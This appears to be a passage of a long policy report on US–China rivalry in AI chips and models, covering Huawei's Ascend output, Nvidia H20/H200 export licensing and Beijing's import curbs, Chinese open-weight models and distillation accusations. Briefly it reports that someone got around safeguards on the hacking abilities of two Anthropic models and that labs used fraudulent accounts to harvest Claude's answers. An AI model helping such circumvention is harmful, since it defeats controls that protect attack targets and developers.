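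The closest published estimate to "less than 1 percent" comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP expected American production in 2026 to equal 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei's to equal between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total, so only the bottom of the range is below 1%. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, cites the estimate as 1–2%. IFP published the estimate in October 2025, five months before Reuters reported the plan for 750,000 chips.

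Combining the two sources gives a higher figure. At 2 petaflops each, 750,000 units of the 950PR would equal about 111,000 B300s, or 1.6% of IFP's American total. Bresnick's percentage is therefore probably too low even for that model, and it omits the other half of Huawei's production.

Other estimates are higher still. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gives one estimate for the production he thought likely and another for twice as many chips.

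| Estimate for 2026 | What it compares | Chinese output as a share of American |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | Huawei's newest chips with all American competitors | under 1% |
| IFP, cited by Feith | Huawei with the United States | 1–2% |
| McGuire, 1 million chips | Huawei with Nvidia | under 3% |
| McGuire, 2 million chips | Huawei with Nvidia | 4% |
| Epoch AI, 1.5 million chips | Huawei with Nvidia | under 4% |
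| IFP, another estimate | China with the United States | 2–5% |

The estimates vary partly because Huawei's share looks larger when it is compared with Nvidia alone than with all American AI chip designers. The type of arithmetic matters even more. In the last row, IFP put the American lead at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether it measured Nvidia's Blackwell chips with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

Reports also differ in what they count as a chip. TrendForce reports a plan for 1.6 million Ascend "units" in 2026. Bloomberg's original report of that plan counted dies, and the 910C and 950 each contain two. The count also included dies that Huawei already had in stock, according to IEEE ComSoc.

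McGuire and Feith argue for strict controls, and according to The Wire China McGuire helped design them, so their lower estimates deserve some suspicion. But even the highest estimate in the table puts China's output at about a twentieth of America's. The 60% price rise for customers also suggests that China's output is limited, since it followed what Huawei described as a tight supply of components.

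### The foreign parts inside

Many of the Ascend chips that made Huawei look like a rival to Nvidia contained foreign-made parts. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules, and that Huawei ordered them through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Epoch AI cites a teardown of an Ascend 910C that found processing dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

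TSMC could in principle have supplied all of Huawei's processing dies until the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model puts Huawei's output at about 300,000 single-die chips and 610,000 two-die chips in late 2024 and 2025. These chips needed about 1.5 million working dies, or 1.9 million if a fifth of the chips failed during packaging. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the dies came from SMIC, so this output is weak evidence of what China could make alone.

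Memory is now the tighter limit. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of these in 2026. By its estimate, 510,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, while only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, which avoid the problem by using slower memory that China can make.

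SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argued in September 2025 that SMIC had enough advanced capacity to make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. If that is right, Huawei's output could rise quickly once CXMT, China's largest memory maker, masters high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow very fast. It still projects that Huawei will make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if Huawei uses Chinese HBM alone, because Nvidia will also grow and its chips will do far more with each gigabyte of memory.

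### Customer turned competitor, or firm held back

In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, ITIF president Castro (2026) sees Huawei as the main beneficiary of American policy. Like other opponents of denial, he argues that denial pushed Chinese companies to build and buy alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives him some support, since that would be up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

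Huawei's software has also improved, though it remains years behind Nvidia's. Reuters' sources said ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR partly because it works better with CUDA than earlier Ascend chips did. Epoch AI thinks feedback from Chinese AI laboratories could improve the software further, as feedback from leading AI companies improved Nvidia's, but that feedback has barely begun. Huawei says 5,270 developers use its AI chip software each month.

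McGuire draws the opposite conclusion, treating Huawei's weakness as proof that the controls work. He says the company "is not a rising competitor" and is falling further behind because SMIC cannot get better tools.

Castro and McGuire are mostly talking about different controls. Limits on Nvidia's sales gave Huawei customers, while limits on TSMC, chipmaking tools and memory took away its means of supplying them. Castro is probably right about the Nvidia limits and McGuire about the others. If Washington had restricted only Nvidia, Huawei could have kept sending its designs to TSMC and would probably be a much stronger competitor today. If it had restricted only manufacturing, Huawei would have had the same trouble making chips and fewer customers for them.

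Castro's account also overstates how much denial drove Huawei's entry into AI chips. Huawei announced its first Ascend chip seven months before the Entity Listing and four years before the AI chip controls.

### Survival, replacement and parity

Huawei has survived. Its revenue is back near its peak, and it can still afford a research budget almost twice that of 2018. It has not recovered the position it had abroad when it was close to becoming the world's largest phone maker.

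Domestic replacement is largely complete in phones, for buyers who don't mind an older manufacturing process, but only partial in AI chips. Forkast expects Huawei to take about half of the Chinese AI chip market and quotes Jensen Huang as saying in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" it. With Nvidia gone, Huawei could take a large share without meeting customers' needs. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, yet leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times.

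Forkast also cites the research firm Bernstein's forecast that Chinese production will exceed domestic demand by 2028. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's memory estimates, unless other Chinese chipmakers grow very quickly or Chinese customers want much less compute than American ones. Higher prices and unfilled orders in 2026 make Epoch AI's view more believable for now.

Huawei has not caught up at the frontier, and its own plans do not show it doing so this decade. Its best hope is a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processing circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. The approach suits China because Chinese companies are strong in chip packaging and can still import most of the tools for joining two layers. Huawei reports that the method raised transistor density by 54% in its 2026 phone chip. AI chips are much larger and produce far more heat, so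 Huawei does not plan to stack its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own chips in 2028, using circuits made on a 1.6-nanometre process.

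## AI chips from 2022 to 2026: whether China bought when it was allowed to

In 2026 Huawei could not make enough AI chips for its customers, and the United States was letting Nvidia sell them a better one, the H200. Chinese companies tried to buy far more H200s than Nvidia had in stock, but their government let in only a small fraction of that number. The plan to keep China dependent by selling to it failed because Beijing blocked most of the sales, a problem that supporters of selling had said little about. But Washington had by then spent more than three years cutting off chips that China was buying, and Beijing might have allowed the sales in 2022.

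### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips but were otherwise little changed. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Two months later the United States banned sales of both models to China.

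The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the 2023 changes as closing loopholes. The new rule dropped the link-speed test and scored each chip on total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, and many chips scoring 2,400 or more needed clearance. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370.

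The rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. This made the H20 good at running models, though it was slow at training them. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Nvidia's revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong, including gaming cards and other products, rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after.

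For the first two years of the controls, Chinese companies bought the weaker chips in large numbers, and Beijing did little to stop them. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 but had not banned it. The companies seem to have paid little attention. According to The Information, they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, perhaps partly because they expected another American ban.

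### The H20 banned, offered again and refused

That ban came in April 2025, when Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. According to Alpha Spread, it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

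Beijing then began to resist purchases more strongly. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia said it did not. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed requiring exporters to build location tracking into advanced chips. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card that needed no American licence.

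Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. This rule was much stricter than the instruction to buy more than half of all chips from Chinese producers, but it did not cover privately funded data centres.

In August, Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). It sold about $50 million worth, or about 2.5% of the low end of that estimate.

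But the H20 was a poor test of whether China would accept dependence. In 16-bit arithmetic it had less than a fifth of the speed of Huawei's 910C, so Beijing could refuse it without giving up much ability to train models. Beijing may also have refused in the hope of a better offer, since Nvidia was already asking Washington to let it sell a version of its newer Blackwell chip. A better offer did come four months later, though there is no direct evidence that Beijing reasoned this way.

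### The H200 on American terms

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of sales. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20 in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, so China would give up much more computing power by refusing it than by refusing the H20.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. A chip such as the H200 qualified for case-by-case review if it scored below 21,000 TPP, had less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and was already on sale in the United States. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay deliveries to American customers, and it could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to those customers.

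An independent American laboratory also had to test samples in the United States before each shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and sending the chips to China through the United States made the 25% charge easier to collect, because Washington charges it as an import tariff. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had left the earlier 15% arrangement open to legal challenge.

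Some of the conditions gave Beijing new reasons for caution. An exporter had to list any users in China who would access the chips remotely, so a Chinese cloud company would have to disclose some of its customers to the American government. The buyer also had to screen its users under American rules.

Chinese companies wanted the chips anyway. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware (*China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*). Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese orders for 2026 totaled more than 2 million chips, at about $27,000 each. Those orders would have been worth $54 billion, about three times what Nvidia had earned in China in its best year.

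### From two million orders to a few shipments

Beijing's first response was confusing. In mid-January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the H200 in. Two weeks later, Reuters' sources said Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with other companies queuing for later approvals (TRT World, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). According to Yang (2026), Jensen Huang replied that Nvidia had received no formal orders and that Beijing might still be reviewing the details.

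By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including the retailer JD.com and the computer maker Lenovo, but Nvidia had delivered nothing to them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Quaggin's (2026) *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that only a "very small quantity of chips" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. If Beijing did approve 400,000 in January, almost none had arrived six months later.

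Beijing was already relenting by then. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that the government planned to let a few companies buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts told her that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers improved. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what Washington had authorised for each, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*. James (2026) noted in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their US-authorised chips outside the mainland.

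By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already cleared American controls and needed only Beijing's import approval.

| Stage in 2025–26 | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026, as reported in December | more than 2 million |
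| American authorisations, if all ten buyers had the same limit | up to 1 million |
| Beijing's reported approvals in January, for three companies | more than 400,000 |
| Beijing's reported plan in July, for all companies | possibly under 200,000 |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | about 20,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips. This fits AsiaOne's report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, if most of the approved buyers got that many. That number is far too small to include the Hong Kong stockpile, most of which Nvidia had presumably not yet counted as sold.

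Beijing gave up a lot of computing power by keeping the Hong Kong chips out. In 16-bit arithmetic, 600,000 H200s are together almost two-thirds as fast as all 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing would have let the chips in at once if it had cared only about computing power.

### What companies wanted and what officials allowed

Prices suggest that Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's chips never went away. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, although more expensive components probably explain some of the rise. Servers with newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, were offered for more than 20 million yuan. Some Nvidia chips reached China illegally throughout these years, so any figure for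 legal purchases understates what Chinese companies used. Nobody has a reliable count of the illegal chips.

Companies also ordered what they could get without a licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American limits, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is almost 15 times the value of the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China that quarter. But the orders may not all be filled, and Beijing had blocked a similar card the year before.

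Market shares changed more slowly than one might expect from these disputes. The research firm IDC has counted the AI cards that suppliers shipped each year for servers in China.

| Year | Cards shipped in China (million) | Nvidia's share | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.1 | 85% | about 14% |
| 2023 | 1.4 | about 85% | 14% |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 70% | 30% |
| 2025 | 4.0 | 55% | 41% |

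Market shares in China hardly changed in 2023, when companies could still buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 for most of the year. Chinese chipmakers gained share in 2024, when the best Nvidia chip legally on sale there was the H20. Beijing had only just begun to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips then, so American controls probably caused most of the early change.

Chinese makers' shipments doubled from about 0.8 million cards in 2024 to more than 1.6 million in 2025. Nvidia's also rose, from about 1.9 million to 2.2 million, so Chinese makers gained mainly from the market's growth rather than by taking Nvidia's existing sales.

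These figures also seem to conflict with Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero by October 2025. He was talking about a single moment and probably about advanced chips, whereas IDC covered a full year that began with heavy H20 sales. IDC also counts a weak card the same as a strong one, so the table is a better guide to who was selling than to who supplied China's computing power.

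Leading Chinese laboratories remained heavily dependent on Nvidia for training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Moonshot used H800s for Kimi K2, and MiniMax used 512 for the final stage of training M1. Both models came out in mid-2025, more than a year and a half after Washington banned the H800. Huawei trained a very large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, but it has unusual reasons to put up with the difficulty of training on Ascend chips and unusually good access to the engineers who designed them. Such disclosures are also selective, since a laboratory that had used smuggled chips would be unlikely to disclose it.

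Beijing's preference for running finished models on Chinese chips fits this pattern. Running models takes many chips but demands less of each one than training does, so Chinese chips are more often good enough. The H200s that Beijing allows in are meant for training, where Huawei has little to sell. This is close to the worst outcome for supporters of chip sales, because these imports add to China's computing power while taking little business from Huawei.

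### Overseas data centres and the November rule

Beijing could be selective about chip imports partly because companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could train models on rented American chips abroad. A Chinese company already needed an American licence to own such chips abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May guidance. But a foreign company could usually buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

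On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration published a rule against this arrangement. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, which DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have far exceeded. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work across linked sites.

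The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned companies that meet certain conditions. According to ABC News, operators abroad must also identify their end users.

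The way the rule came about gives Beijing little reason to expect steady American policy, because Beijing would have to guess which department will make the next decision. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late against one overseas provider. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

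The next day Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Given the stock in Hong Kong, Beijing's refusals are a likelier cause of the halt than the new rule, which did not forbid licensed sales to mainland customers. Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid political trouble after Huang's resignation. Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no sales of licensed Hopper products to China. That alone would have meant little, because Nvidia had also assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China in its previous forecast, and then sold $2.4 billion. Her statement did not cover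 the RTX Pro cards, which companies had ordered in much larger numbers.

If Washington can enforce the November rule, Beijing will face a harder choice. Until now, it could keep H200s out of mainland data centres while Chinese companies trained on American chips in Malaysia. Without access to those chips, each H200 Beijing refuses will set Chinese laboratories back further. If Washington still allows the sale, Beijing's response to the next request to import chips will show how much it is willing to give up for self-reliance.

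### Whether the offer came too late

Opponents of denial can argue that China would have accepted American chips if Washington had never restricted them. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia had 85% of the market. Beijing was already paying for alternatives, but it let companies choose what to buy until almost two years after the controls began. It began firmly refusing American chips only after Washington had cut off the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

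By that point Washington had withdrawn Nvidia's main products for China three times in two and a half years. In the earlier numerical example, a home industry was worth building once the yearly risk of a cut-off passed one in six. Anyone who had lived through these three bans would have put the risk higher. Chinese chips had also improved. In 2022, a ban on Nvidia in state-funded data centres would have left many of them with little to install, but by late 2025 they could use Ascend chips.

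The strongest evidence against the case for selling comes from products that the United States was willing to sell. In May 2014, four years before the ZTE ban and eight before the AI chip rules, Beijing barred Windows 8 from new government computers. Later that year it told banks to move towards "secure and controllable" technology. Edward Snowden had recently revealed the extent of American electronic spying, so Beijing feared espionage as well as a cut-off. That makes the example more damaging to the case for selling, because a reliable supply of AI chips would not have removed the fear of espionage.

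The easing of July 2026 also suggests that lost trust alone does not explain China's decisions. Washington had done little since January to make itself look like a safer supplier, yet Beijing went from blocking the H200 to admitting some. Chinese companies were short of chips for training, and domestic makers could not fill the gap. Beijing wanted foreign technology that helped its own industry, and accepted finished chips only when it had to. In August 2025, when Beijing was discouraging purchases of finished H20s, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials in the trade talks wanted Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to build AI chips.

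If the United States had not imposed export controls in 2022, Beijing would probably still have kept subsidising Huawei and pushed Nvidia out of government and state-funded data centres once a Chinese chip was good enough. But it would have had much less reason to interfere with ByteDance or Alibaba, which would probably have kept buying Nvidia's best chips. Huawei would then have had fewer customers and less help with its software. If this guess is right, the United States lost much of the private Chinese market because of the controls, and that market was most of what it could have kept by continuing to sell. The controls also denied private Chinese companies much better chips for several years.

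The terms of the offer mattered as well as its date. In 2026 Washington was offering an older-generation chip, with a 25% charge, under licences it could refuse or withdraw. Its commerce secretary had already described the aim as addiction. Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer with stable rules and no such stated aim.

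## AI models: whether access or exclusion made China's developers independent

Washington and Beijing took turns closing the chip market, but it was mostly American companies that shut Chinese developers out of AI models. Meta, however, gave its Llama models away. Because Chinese developers could use some American models and were shut out of others during the same few years, it is harder to say whether access or exclusion made them independent.

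### What the user keeps

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so a customer who loses access keeps only the answers already received. But hosted models create little lock-in, because most take in and return text, and a customer can usually switch by changing a few lines of code and retesting its prompts. A customer depends on one model only while no other can do the job nearly as well.

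A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once a company has downloaded it. The company needs the developer again only if it wants a newer version and cannot train one itself. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Llama, although Meta's licence forbids military use.

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a normal way for a company to make cheaper versions of its own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. The weaker model keeps what it has learned, but a laboratory that relies on distillation needs new answers each time the leading models improve. This reliance comes closest to the dependence that supporters of selling hope for, except that the American companies are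 trying to stop distillation by competitors.

### Starting from Llama

Meta released the first Llama to researchers in February 2023, and its weights leaked within days. That November the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi, a model with Llama's structure and a few renamed components, and changed the names back after outsiders noticed. Alibaba's first paper on its Qwen models and DeepSeek's first paper on its own models also describe designs that largely follow Llama's. All three companies trained their own weights rather than using Meta's.

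Others were soon building on Chinese models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Wang Jin and colleagues, counts the modified versions of similar American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard. For a pair released in the first half of 2024, there were 287 versions of Meta's Llama model and 33 of Alibaba's Qwen model. For a pair of smaller models released that autumn, there were 55 of Meta's and 207 of Alibaba's. Two pairs are not much evidence, but they suggest that Qwen had become a common starting point less than two years after Llama's first release.

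### Shutting Chinese users out

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and Chinese censors blocked it. Chinese programmers could still connect their software to OpenAI's models, but in June 2024 the company warned that it would cut off unsupported countries from 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, a start-up known abroad as Z.ai, offered free use of their models to programmers who switched.

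The absence of OpenAI's products probably brought Chinese developers customers, and RTÉ credits it with spurring the growth of Chinese models. But OpenAI's 2024 block on China can't have started their work. Baidu and Alibaba launched models in 2023, and two months before the block DeepSeek released V2, which set off a price war in China. Beijing's censorship also protected Chinese developers from ChatGPT, regardless of OpenAI's restrictions.

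Anthropic went further in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It had already barred users in China, but Chinese companies were gaining access through subsidiaries abroad. From September 2025 it refused service to any company majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever that company operated.

The following June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Someone had reportedly found a way around safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned to foreign users on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

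That order changed little for Chinese developers because Anthropic had already barred them. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips and servers, not models. In late 2026, the main barriers to Chinese use of American models were therefore the companies' own bans and whatever the US government required of each company. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers had let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

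### Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model yet, and Moonshot promised performance close to Fable 5's at a fraction of the cost, according to Fortune (2026).

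K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* British and American government testers found a wider gap in hacking. K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded six or seven times. On a set of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models averaged 20. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would not have seen the same gap.

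Estimates of the overall gap vary with the test and the month. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and by seven on average. The gap then seemed to narrow. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

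By 8 December, the ten best models in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were all American. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, as Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap had been 4 points in January, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis had since changed its test to give more weight to complex tasks and to questions it keeps private. On the new test alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as American companies released new models.

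Chinese models had also lost their price advantage on that test. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. The claim that Chinese developers have nearly caught up was plausible in the summer of 2026 but looks wrong now.

### How much came from distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training systems. If these accusations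 are accurate, two years of exclusion had not made these companies independent of American models.

The American government has made claims that go beyond the evidence it published. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot drew mainly on a different model, Claude Opus. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Two months later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing so (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

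Three American security agencies called distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). But they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could therefore have used GPT-5's answers only to train later updates to those models, not the original versions that made it famous.

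China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations of distillation lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that the American disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

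If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for the first stage of training Qwen 3. Distilled answers matter more in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and use tools and good examples are scarce. They could have saved Alibaba many experiments there, but it still needed its own compute to build the underlying model.

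The gap was wider at the end of 2026, as one would expect if Chinese developers had relied heavily on distillation and American companies were getting better at preventing it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the crackdown on distillation among Chinese developers' difficulties, along with export controls and still-maturing Chinese chips. These pressures arrived together, and American developers were also speeding up, so the gap alone doesn't show how much distillation had helped.

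### Copying code after American announcements

Jin and colleagues studied whether programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, responded to American policy. A programmer who "forks" a project copies it into a personal account, usually to use or change it. The study covered the weeks around four measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It compared the number of forks with the number in the week before each measure.

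Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. That is about one extra copy a week for every seven projects in the Chinese group and every 83 in the American group. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to chips.

Jin and colleagues call this an association, not an effect, and one reason for caution is how they located programmers. They guessed the country from the time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If they used universal time, as GitHub's records do, the Chinese group also includes the European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese group covers 18 hours and the American group six, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in China. The measured rise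 was about 12 times as large in the Chinese group, but a burst of interest in Europe or India could have added to it.

Programmers may have been responding to DeepSeek's release of V3, which came less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. By the same rough measure, Chinese programmers kept copying Llama 3 after American interest had levelled off, so tighter controls did not end their use of American models.

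Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, China gained on the United States in papers about using less compute. But they compared the number of papers, so China would also have gained if its researchers had simply published more about AI in general.

### What Chinese developers copied and invented

Borrowing from Meta's Llama did not lock DeepSeek into imitation. Its January 2024 model followed Llama's design, but V2, released four months later, had a substantially different one. Moonshot then based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's design instead of Meta's. A software developer can try out a change in days or weeks, whereas Soviet engineers who copied IBM had to prepare a factory for each new computer.

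| Method | Where it came from | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design of the early models | Meta's Llama | Design work |
| Training on another model's answers | An established method, applied to American models according to their developers | Experiments and expert labour |
| Mixture of experts | Google and others, refined by DeepSeek | Calculation |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | Memory |
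| Group comparison in training | DeepSeek, 2024 | Calculation and memory |
| Muon training method | An American researcher, extended by Moonshot | Calculation |

A mixture-of-experts model has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%. Latent attention compresses the data that a model stores about earlier text while generating more. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93% less memory for this data than its previous large model.

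Group comparison simplifies reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores. Developers often train a second model to estimate how well each attempt should score. DeepSeek avoided this by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. Moonshot adapted Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, to much larger models, and reported that it needed roughly half the compute of the standard method.

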